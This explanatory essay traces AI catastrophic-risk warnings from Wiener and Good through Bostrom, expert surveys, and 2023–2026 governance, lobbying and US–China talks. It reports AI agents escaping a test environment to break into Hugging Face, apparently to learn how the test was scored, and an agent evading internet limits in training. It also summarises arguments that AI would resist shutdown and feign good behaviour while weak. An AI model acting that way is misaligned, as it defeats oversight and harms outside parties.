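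In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that a machine might do exactly what people had told it to do, too fast for them to stop it, even if this wasn't what they wanted. He warned that a machine trained on a war game could win on points and destroy the country it was meant to serve if the rules for winning didn't match the country's real interests.

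Arthur Samuel, whose draughts-playing program Wiener had discussed, replied in the same journal that a machine has no will and produces only what people have put into it. But Wiener's argument did not require the machine to have a will, because the danger in his example came from a goal that people had given it.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued that machine intelligence could increase rapidly. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it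 was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good's paper was only partly a warning. He began it by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. According to the writer James Barrat, Good suspected by the late 1990s that the word "survival" should have been "extinction".

His argument shows that a machine could improve itself, but not how far this would go. Suppose a machine's first redesign adds 10 percent to its original ability, and each later gain is four-fifths of the one before (8 percent, then 6.4 percent, and so on). The gains add up to only 50 percent (10 ÷ (1 − 0.8)). If each gain is instead larger than the last, the machine's ability keeps growing until it runs out of a resource such as computing power. Later disputes about the intelligence explosion were largely about which case is more realistic.

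### From Yudkowsky to the open letter

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. He soon decided that superintelligence would be dangerous unless its designers worked out how to give it the right goals. In a chapter published in 2008, he argued that people wrongly expect an AI to have human motives, and that an AI could kill people without hating them, because it might have another use for their atoms.

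Yudkowsky also expected the change to be sudden. LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion* summarises the scenario, in which an AI of roughly human ability acquires a great deal of computing power, tests hundreds of alternative designs for itself and quickly becomes superintelligent. In a 2008 debate, the economist Robin Hanson objected that progress usually comes from many small innovations by many competing groups, so no single project would get that far ahead. Yudkowsky later wrote a long paper on how much further improvement each improvement would bring, and called this question an open problem.

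The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these ideas to a much wider audience with *Superintelligence* (2014). His main argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence and goals are separate. A very capable system could have almost any final goal, including a pointless one such as making paperclips.
2. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to avoid being switched off, to keep its goal unchanged and to acquire resources.
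3. If one system improves much faster than its rivals, it could become powerful enough that nobody can stop it.
4. A system with bad goals would have reason to behave well while it was weak, so good behaviour in tests would not prove that it was safe.

The third step depends on how fast the change happens, which Yudkowsky and Hanson debated. The first two steps don't depend on speed, but the first shows only that bad goals are possible. How likely they are depends on how engineers build and train the system.

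In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with threats to human survival, published an open letter after a conference in Puerto Rico. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many leading AI researchers signed it. Its tone was much milder than Bostrom's. The signatories thought AI might help end disease and poverty. They called for research to make it robust and beneficial, but did not ask governments to restrict it. Musk went further in July 2017, when he urged American state governors to regulate AI before it did serious harm.

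### What did the official panels conclude?

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, carried out the first large expert review. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, assembled a panel in 2008 that met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), Horvitz and his co-chair Bart Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The panel suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely.

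Horvitz and Selman gave few reasons for this confidence. They noted that progress in AI had been slow enough to disappoint many researchers. Some panellists wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better and estimate its likelihood, which suggests that the panel had dismissed the idea before studying it closely. The panel took other dangers more seriously, and recommended work on verifying the behaviour of complex systems and on defences against malicious software that could learn and reason.

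In a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency because the warnings came from outside the field and seemed alarmist. Five years later, many researchers had changed their minds. Machines were finally learning to interpret images and sound using neural networks, which process data through layers of simple connected units. Many researchers had abandoned this approach and had not predicted its success.

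Horvitz then founded a study at Stanford University that is meant to last a century. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) included loss of control among the topics the study should cover. The first study panel had the narrower task of considering life in a typical North American city up to 2030, excluding military uses of AI.

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), written by a seventeen-member panel for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panellists feared that suspicion of AI would slow its development or drive it underground, which would hinder work on safety. They also wrote that superhuman robots were not on the horizon and probably not possible.

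Few people who warned about AI had claimed that the threat was imminent. The stronger claim, that superhuman robots were probably impossible, was more contentious. The physicist Max Tegmark said in a news report, reposted by the website Gotcha!, that some AI researchers considered that claim too pessimistic. Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, agreed that there was no imminent threat but questioned whether the panel's outlook was too rosy.

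The Stanford panel's verdict was not fully independent of the earlier one. Five of the seventeen panellists, and four of the seven members of the committee that oversaw them, are listed as participants in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*.

A month later, a White House technology committee published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", for several reasons:

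- General AI, which could match people across the full range of mental tasks, was at least decades away. Attempts to reach it by extending specialised systems had made little progress.
- Past forecasts had been far too optimistic. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty.
- An intelligence explosion might not happen. Machines could continue to improve gradually even after they surpassed people.
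- The best policies for the near future were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. The government should deal with existing safety and security problems and pay for research on longer-term ones.

The last reason was the most useful, because officials could act without first settling the argument about superintelligence. But it holds only while the two sides want the same policies. Someone who expects superintelligence within twenty years may also want rules that take years to negotiate and would be hard to justify if the fears were wrong.

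President Barack Obama made a similar assumption about time in an interview with *Wired*. He thought it prudent to watch for signs of general intelligence, so that future generations could see it coming and work out what to do. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as Yudkowsky's organisation was later called, quotes the interview.

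In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Bill Hibbard, who had written a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, argued that the report's recommendations on openness were weak because officials underestimated the technology. He wanted the public to have democratic control over its development.

### Why did critics reject the warnings?

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu and a former member of the AAAI panel, made the best-known objection in 2015. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might face both problems one day but could not usefully solve either in advance. Engineers usually learn to make a machine safe by studying how it fails, and nobody could study a superintelligence.

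Russell later answered that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. His reply is a good one if people are trying to build general AI, as several companies already were, but it does not show that early research would be useful. Bostrom's institute tried to show this in its submission to the White House, which listed four problems ready for study. These included how to stop a system from exploiting loopholes in the goal it was given and how to ensure that it had no incentive to resist interruption. Researchers could test solutions to both on existing systems, though the results might not apply to much more capable ones.

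Other critics doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder the remaining problems become. If so, each improvement an AI made to itself would be smaller than the last. This is plausible, since many sciences need more and more researchers to keep making discoveries at the same rate. But if a machine could do research and people could copy it cheaply, the number of researchers would greatly increase.

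The White House received 161 submissions, and the selection published by MIRI includes several sceptical ones. The US Chamber of Commerce thought fears of rogue AI assumed that machines could become conscious and acquire a will. Samuel had made the same argument in 1960, and it had the same weakness. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, made the better point that nobody had quantified the risk, so officials should not treat it as known. A group of AI specialists in the Association for Computing Machinery worried about exaggeration in both directions. If people expected too much from AI, they might use it carelessly, and their disappointment could lead to cuts in research.

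AAAI's submission dismissed superintelligence as a worry of prominent people from other disciplines, although Russell and some other AI researchers shared that worry. But AAAI wanted the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering, and it suggested limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could oversee them.

Other critics thought AI was already dangerous. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, a member of the Stanford panel, argued in *Nature* in 2016 that fears about the distant future were distracting researchers from the harm existing systems were doing. Courts, employers and the police were using software that could treat people unfairly, often people with little power to object. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs for identifying a person's gender from a photograph misclassified up to 34.7 percent of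 darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men.

These harms were measurable, and companies could fix some of them immediately. The argument that they deserved more attention doesn't depend on whether superintelligence is possible. The charge of distraction is harder to prove, because it assumes that people who worry about one danger worry less about the other. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested that assumption in experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Reading about AI as a threat to human survival made participants more worried about that threat but no less worried about present harms. They measured public opinion, so their result doesn't rule out competition for research money or lawmakers' time.

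### What did AI researchers think?

The critics and the official panels represented only part of the field. Three surveys asked researchers to suppose that machines would one day match or surpass people at most or all work, and then to assign probabilities to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller conducted the first. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the second. The research group AI Impacts conducted the third in 2022, repeating the second.

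| Survey | People invited | People who answered | Probability of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 549, from two conferences, a Greek AI society and a list of highly cited authors | 170 (31 percent) | Mean of 18 percent overall, 8 percent among highly cited authors |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 1,634 authors at two machine-learning conferences | 352 (21 percent) | Median of 5 percent |
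| AI Impacts, 2022 | About 4,270 authors at the same conferences | 738 (17 percent) | Median of 5 percent, mean of 14 percent |

In the first survey, "extremely bad" meant an existential catastrophe, while the other two gave human extinction as an example. The first survey's high figure came partly from people at a conference on general AI, who were unusually interested in the subject. The later surveys are better evidence because they covered mainstream researchers.

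Most of the people invited to take the 2022 survey did not reply, and those who worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. But even if nobody else was worried, more than two hundred researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or higher.

The answers also depended on wording. Researchers in 2016 gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. When the question was about automating every occupation, the estimate was 122 years, although the two events are nearly the same. In 2022 a separate group gave a median probability of 10 percent to extinction or a similar disaster caused by loss of control over AI. That is twice the median for all extremely bad outcomes, which should include it. The answers show that many researchers took the danger seriously, but they are not careful measurements of it.

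Oren Etzioni, who had served on both the AAAI and Stanford panels, drew the opposite conclusion from a 2016 poll of 193 AAAI fellows. None of the 80 who replied expected superintelligence within ten years, and 92.5 percent thought it was more than 25 years away or would never happen. Allan Dafoe and Russell objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. The two results are compatible, since a researcher can expect superintelligence in fifty years and still give it a 5 percent chance of ending in disaster.

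A larger survey of 2,778 researchers in 2023 again found a median of 5 percent, but these researchers expected machines to surpass people at every task 13 years sooner than the 2022 group had.

### Whose forecasts were wrong?

Several people who warned about AI expected superhuman AI much too soon. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist by 2000, according to SuperintelligenceRecord, a site that collects failed predictions. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his own small team to produce a superhuman AI by 2020, and probably around 2008 or 2010. He was also wrong about who would make the progress, which up to 2022 came mainly from competing companies that trained ever larger neural networks. Hanson's expectations were closer to what happened.

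Sceptics, by contrast, underestimated AI progress. The Stanford panel wrote that each use of AI needed years of specialised research and its own carefully built system. Four years later, OpenAI released GPT-3, which it had trained only to predict text but which could also translate, answer questions and write simple code. Experts told the White House that progress in transfer learning, where a system applies what it learned in one task to others, would be one sign that general AI was approaching. By 2019, transfer learning was a standard way to build language software.

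Some forecasting errors had little to do with how worried the forecaster was about AI. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that a program might beat the world's best Go player in about a decade, and one beat a leading champion in 2016. Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT could write passable ones by the end of 2022. But the Stanford panel thought self-driving cars would soon be commonplace. Ten years later, driverless taxis operate in some cities, but most people still drive themselves.

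The White House committee's forecast that general AI was at least decades away can't be fully tested before 2036. But the committee used past errors selectively. It cited Simon's chess prediction as a reason to expect slow progress, even though it noted elsewhere that recent progress had surprised experts. The best program's error rate on a well-known image recognition test had fallen from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015. Because experts had erred in both directions, there was reason to prepare for general AI arriving early as well as late.

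## What have governments done about AI warnings since 2023?

Until 2022, people who warned about AI usually asked for research. In 2023 some of them began to ask for limits. Governments responded within months, mostly by paying for assessments and accepting voluntary promises from AI companies. The few binding rules mainly require companies to assess dangers, publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and none of them limits how capable an AI system may be.

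### What the warnings of 2023 asked for

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable successor to the model behind ChatGPT. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letter of 2015, published another. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* says the main request was for AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024) reports more than 30,000 signatories. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response.

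On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes it in full. The signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The statement named no policy, so people who disagreed about policy could all sign it. According to *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post from the same day, the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no executives from Meta.

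On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing that a federal agency should license the most capable models and withdraw the licence of any company that broke safety standards. In July Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned the Senate that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out large biological attacks. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system that September, but Congress did not adopt it.

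In November 2023, Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They accepted that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together, but each country remained free to choose its own policies.

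### Research and assessment

Britain used the summit to launch the first AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It also asked Bengio to lead a report on the state of the science, according to a ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament. The United States announced its own institute the same month. Neither institute began with a legal power to demand access to models, so each could test a model before its release only if the company agreed. Both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025.

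Bengio's project became the International AI Safety Report. In the first full edition, published in January 2025, 96 experts reviewed what general-purpose AI could do, what might go wrong and how well the known safeguards worked. They deliberately recommended no policies. A second edition followed in February 2026.

The UN General Assembly created a separate scientific panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 members and a mandate that excludes military uses. It approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

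### Voluntary promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised President Biden that they would test their models before releasing them and share information about risks. Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to decide what level of risk was intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

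The Seoul promise was the closest leading companies had come to jointly accepting a limit on dangerous models. But each company set its own threshold and judged whether it had crossed it, and no government could punish a company for abandoning the promise.

### Binding rules

In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that required companies to tell the government when they trained models using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No company was known to have used that many calculations at the time. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

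Other governments passed laws, or tried to:

| Rule | Status | Main duties for developers of the largest models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, section on general-purpose models | Applies since August 2025 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model against theft |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors |
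| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a plan for catastrophic risks, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours |

The European Commission proposed the EU law in 2021 to regulate risky uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and not in response to warnings of catastrophe. Its draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added these during the negotiations, and ChatGPT's success made them a central issue. All developers of general-purpose models have to document how their models work and respect copyright. The law addresses catastrophe mainly through its duties on systemic risk, which apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of Biden's threshold.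 The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide sales.

The link to the warnings of 2023 is much more direct in California. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. The bill was meant to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing in part that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. That is a fair point, but it supports a broader law. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only very large models.

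California's SB 53 is weaker than Wiener's earlier bill. He dropped the requirements for outside audits and for the ability to shut a model down, and kept mainly the disclosure rules. New York's legislature voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version much closer to California's law. Illinois legislators took up the same subject in SB 315.

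Many other AI rules address concerns other than extinction. Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by software used in hiring, lending and housing, the kind of harm that had worried Crawford and Calo in 2016. In November 2026 voters in 43 cities restricted data centre construction, largely because of its effects on local communities and electricity bills. These restrictions might slow AI development as a side effect.

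### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, could attack computer systems. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this the first known attack by a group of agents acting without permission. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

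METR thought the agents in the break-in were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored. The break-in was not a catastrophe, but it made Wiener's 1960 warning about a similar danger more concrete. He had described a machine that pursues the goal people gave it in a way they did not want.

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day.

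As introduced, the bill would probably not have covered the break-in that prompted it. It excludes incidents during structured tests, and the agents were taking part in a test. It also applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI had not released the model the agents used.

### The pauses and the accord

AI companies slowed some of their own work. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes a two-week pause in part of its training in August and a longer delay to its largest planned training run. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI then announced a wider pause for its most capable models, to last until it was confident it had better safeguards.

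The 2023 letter asked all laboratories to pause together for at least six months. These pauses were separate, and each company decided what to stop and when to resume. A company that pauses alone may fall behind competitors, which gives it a reason to keep the pause short.

Amodei addressed this problem on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised OpenAI would match it. The other two need the agreement of competitors or governments. Employees of AI companies also published an open letter in 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*.

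On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House. Infobae describes it as a promise of self-regulation, with internal controls, oversight by company boards and outside audits. The companies did not promise to slow their work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court.

Trump has refused to go further. After meeting Chinese president Xi Jinping in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His administration has also opposed others' rules. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the administration wrote to the leader of Utah's senate in February to oppose a Republican's AI safety bill. The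 bill had passed a House committee without a dissenting vote, but it died in the state senate.

### Talks between the United States and China

At the September meeting, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The main difference is that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

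Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the trip, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement he described is broader than the one Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also hard to verify, because neither country can easily see how the other's officers use software.

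The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough in Shenzhen. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Xi asked for cooperation to keep AI under human control, while Trump told the same summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation. So far China and the United States have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but not to restrict what their companies build.

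### Which laws did AI companies support?

Several companies that warned about AI also opposed particular laws, and OpenAI is the clearest example. Altman asked for licensing in May 2023, but TIME reported a month later that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to regulate general-purpose models more lightly. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that rules for the most capable models should come from the federal government. In September 2026, according to Reuters, it was pressing for mandatory national rules. These positions are compatible, but a company that opposes state laws while Congress fails to act will face few rules.

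Anthropic has supported more regulation. After Wiener weakened SB 1047 at Anthropic's suggestion, the company judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The company later endorsed SB 53.

Andrew Ng, who had compared fears about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, suggested in 2023 that big companies were promoting fear of extinction to win rules that would hurt smaller competitors. Licensing could well hurt those competitors. But Hinton and Bengio had no big company to protect, so Ng's theory doesn't explain why they signed the statement.

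The longest dispute has been over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. According to Minkin's *As Washington debates major tech and AI policy changes*, large technology companies heavily backed the plan, and eight of them spent $36 million on lobbying in the first half of that year. Amodei publicly opposed the plan, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

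In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a milder version that would have overridden state rules for three years. Companies have a reasonable argument for a single standard, since fifty different laws would be expensive to follow. The most important question is whether states could still pass stricter laws than the federal one. In November, Trahan proposed changing their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that stricter state laws would remain in force.

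### Lobbying and elections

Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025, 168 percent more than three years earlier. They made up about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Much of their lobbying was about issues such as export controls and electricity prices, so the total doesn't measure opposition to safety rules.

AI companies' spending on lobbying kept rising in 2026. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million from July to September, 61 percent more than in the same months of 2025. According to Infobae, the companies reported less in their own filings: $1.53 million for OpenAI, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $2.15 million for Nvidia, a total of $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods. These make the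 companies hard to compare with each other, but they don't explain why the total is lower than POGO's estimate. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in those months.

People in the industry spent far more on the congressional elections of November 2026. Two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, supported opposite policies. The figures in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

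| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Stricter oversight of AI | Light federal regulation |
| Backers | Dario Amodei and other safety advocates | Investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others |
| Spending | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |

Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit linked to the network, on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. Brockman's gifts to Leading the Future came from him, not OpenAI.

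The success rates are weak evidence of how much influence either network had. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway, and Sledge found that only 5 percent of the industry's direct spending went to contested general-election races.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote New York's RAISE Act. He ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Public First spent $15 million to support him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and he lost. His defeat could discourage other politicians from proposing such laws. But Leading the Future also lost a planned second gift of $25 million, which Brockman withdrew after OpenAI employees protested. Wiener, who wrote California's law, was elected to Congress in November with Public First's help.

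Voters were more worried about AI than one would guess from these sums. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds expected it to do society more harm than good. But Keith (2026) notes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by December. Democrats, who are generally more willing to regulate AI, will control both houses from January 2027. However, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats will have 56 seats there, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Even a bill that every Democrat supports would need four Republican votes, and Trump could still veto it.

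## Does the climate lag tell us what to expect with AI?

In 1988 the Toronto conference called for a 20 percent cut in carbon dioxide emissions, and the first binding limits took effect 17 years later. The Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs in March 2023. If AI policy followed the same schedule, governments would start enforcing limits in 2040. But Finland began taxing carbon 18 months after the Toronto conference. The same delay for AI would have put the first binding rule in September 2024. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, that month.

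A forecast with a range that wide is no use. The climate case can help only if the factors that delayed climate policy also affect AI policy.

### Who has compared the two?

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and three co-authors compared AI with biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids in a 2022 book chapter. According to GCRI's *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks*, they concluded that a danger's severity may not be enough to make people act, and that success often depends on winning over those who would lose from the policy. They treat the fossil-fuel industry's campaign as one path AI companies could follow. Asteroids are their encouraging example, because officials learned to take seriously a danger people had once laughed at. But looking for asteroids costs very little, and no industry loses money from it.

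In *Warnings* (2017), two former White House security officials, Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, studied experts whom decision-makers had ignored before disasters such as Hurricane Katrina. They listed reasons why people reject accurate warnings, including that the event has never happened before and that it sounds outlandish. They then applied the list to warnings that were still unresolved, including James Hansen's about rapid sea level rise and Eliezer Yudkowsky's about AI. Both reasons fit AI better than climate change. But many mistaken predictions also sound outlandish, so the list can't show that Yudkowsky is right.

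In a 2026 essay in *Resources*, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, an author who studies how changes in energy affect workers called AI "climate change on steroids." The author sees both dangers as global and possibly irreversible, but expects the worst AI risks within years instead of decades. In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren argues that both are mainly policy problems, and that a lack of political will holds back progress more than a lack of technical solutions. That is easier to defend for climate, because engineers already know how to generate electricity without coal, while nobody has shown how to control an AI system much more capable than people.

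### Is there a Keeling curve for AI?

Charney's group could start from physics that other scientists could check, such as the figure of about 4 watts per square metre of heating from doubled carbon dioxide. Baum pointed out in 2018 that anyone can demonstrate the basic physics of greenhouse gases in a laboratory, whereas forecasts about superintelligence depend on the much less settled idea of intelligence. He therefore thought researchers were less likely to reach a consensus on AI than on climate change. Researchers also can't safely test an AI system if its mere existence might be catastrophic.

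Uncertainty alone didn't determine how fast governments acted. They agreed to limit CFCs before anyone had proved what caused the ozone hole, and the US Senate opposed a treaty like Kyoto after the IPCC had detected human influence on the climate. The more practical problem for AI is that, without a theory of how it causes harm, lawmakers don't know what to limit. The EU and California use the number of calculations in a model's training, but nobody knows how much risk a given number adds, whereas scientists can estimate how much warming a tonne of coal causes.

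The nearest thing to a common yardstick comes from METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. It measures the length of task that an AI system can complete:

1. Skilled people carry out a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
2. AI systems attempt the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, which has roughly the form p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k). Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
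4. The system's "time horizon" is h, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts it at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The increase from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours is 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or one every four and a half months. METR found in March 2026 that its method had overstated recent horizons by up to 20 percent, but at this rate an error of that size amounts to only about six weeks of progress.

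A 50 percent success rate is a low standard for most work. METR's original 2025 study found that the horizon for 80 percent success was roughly a fifth as long as the horizon for 50 percent. If the curve relating success to task length keeps that shape, a system with a 16-hour horizon at 50 percent would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about three hours, and 95 percent of the time only on tasks of about half an hour. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because METR has to be able to score the results.

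METR estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Keeling's instruments could measure carbon dioxide however high it rose. A more serious difference is that carbon dioxide causes warming, and Charney's group could estimate how much warming a given increase would cause. No equation converts a 16-hour time horizon into a chance of catastrophe, which also depends on what a system tries to do and who controls it.

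METR's figures are still good evidence that AI is changing quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have both used them to estimate that time horizons double about every four months. AI researchers have better evidence of a trend than Callendar had in 1938, when he tried to establish one from scattered old measurements. But they are further from linking the trend to harm than climate scientists were in 1965.

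### Would anyone recognise an alarm?

Charney's group feared that people would get no clear warning until a good deal of climate change was inevitable, because the ocean delays warming at the surface. No physical process delays the effects of AI in this way, and a dangerous system could do visible damage on its first day. Signs of the worst failures could still come late if, as Nick Bostrom argued, a system with bad goals behaved well while it was weak. Charney's group estimated the ocean delay at a few decades, but nobody can make a similar estimate for Bostrom's scenario.

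Yudkowsky gave a different reason to expect no warning in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He began with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported the smoke. When two actors sat in the room and ignored it, only one person in ten reported it. Yudkowsky argued that smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but that an alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected that no event would make it acceptable to react to general AI in the same way, and thought many experts would still be calling it decades away shortly before it arrived.

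He also recalled asking a panel of well-known AI researchers what they were confident AI could not do within two years. One named a test of common sense in which a program must work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs scored 50 to 60 percent at the time, and the researcher did not expect them to reach 80 or 90. They reached about 90 percent in 2019, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed.

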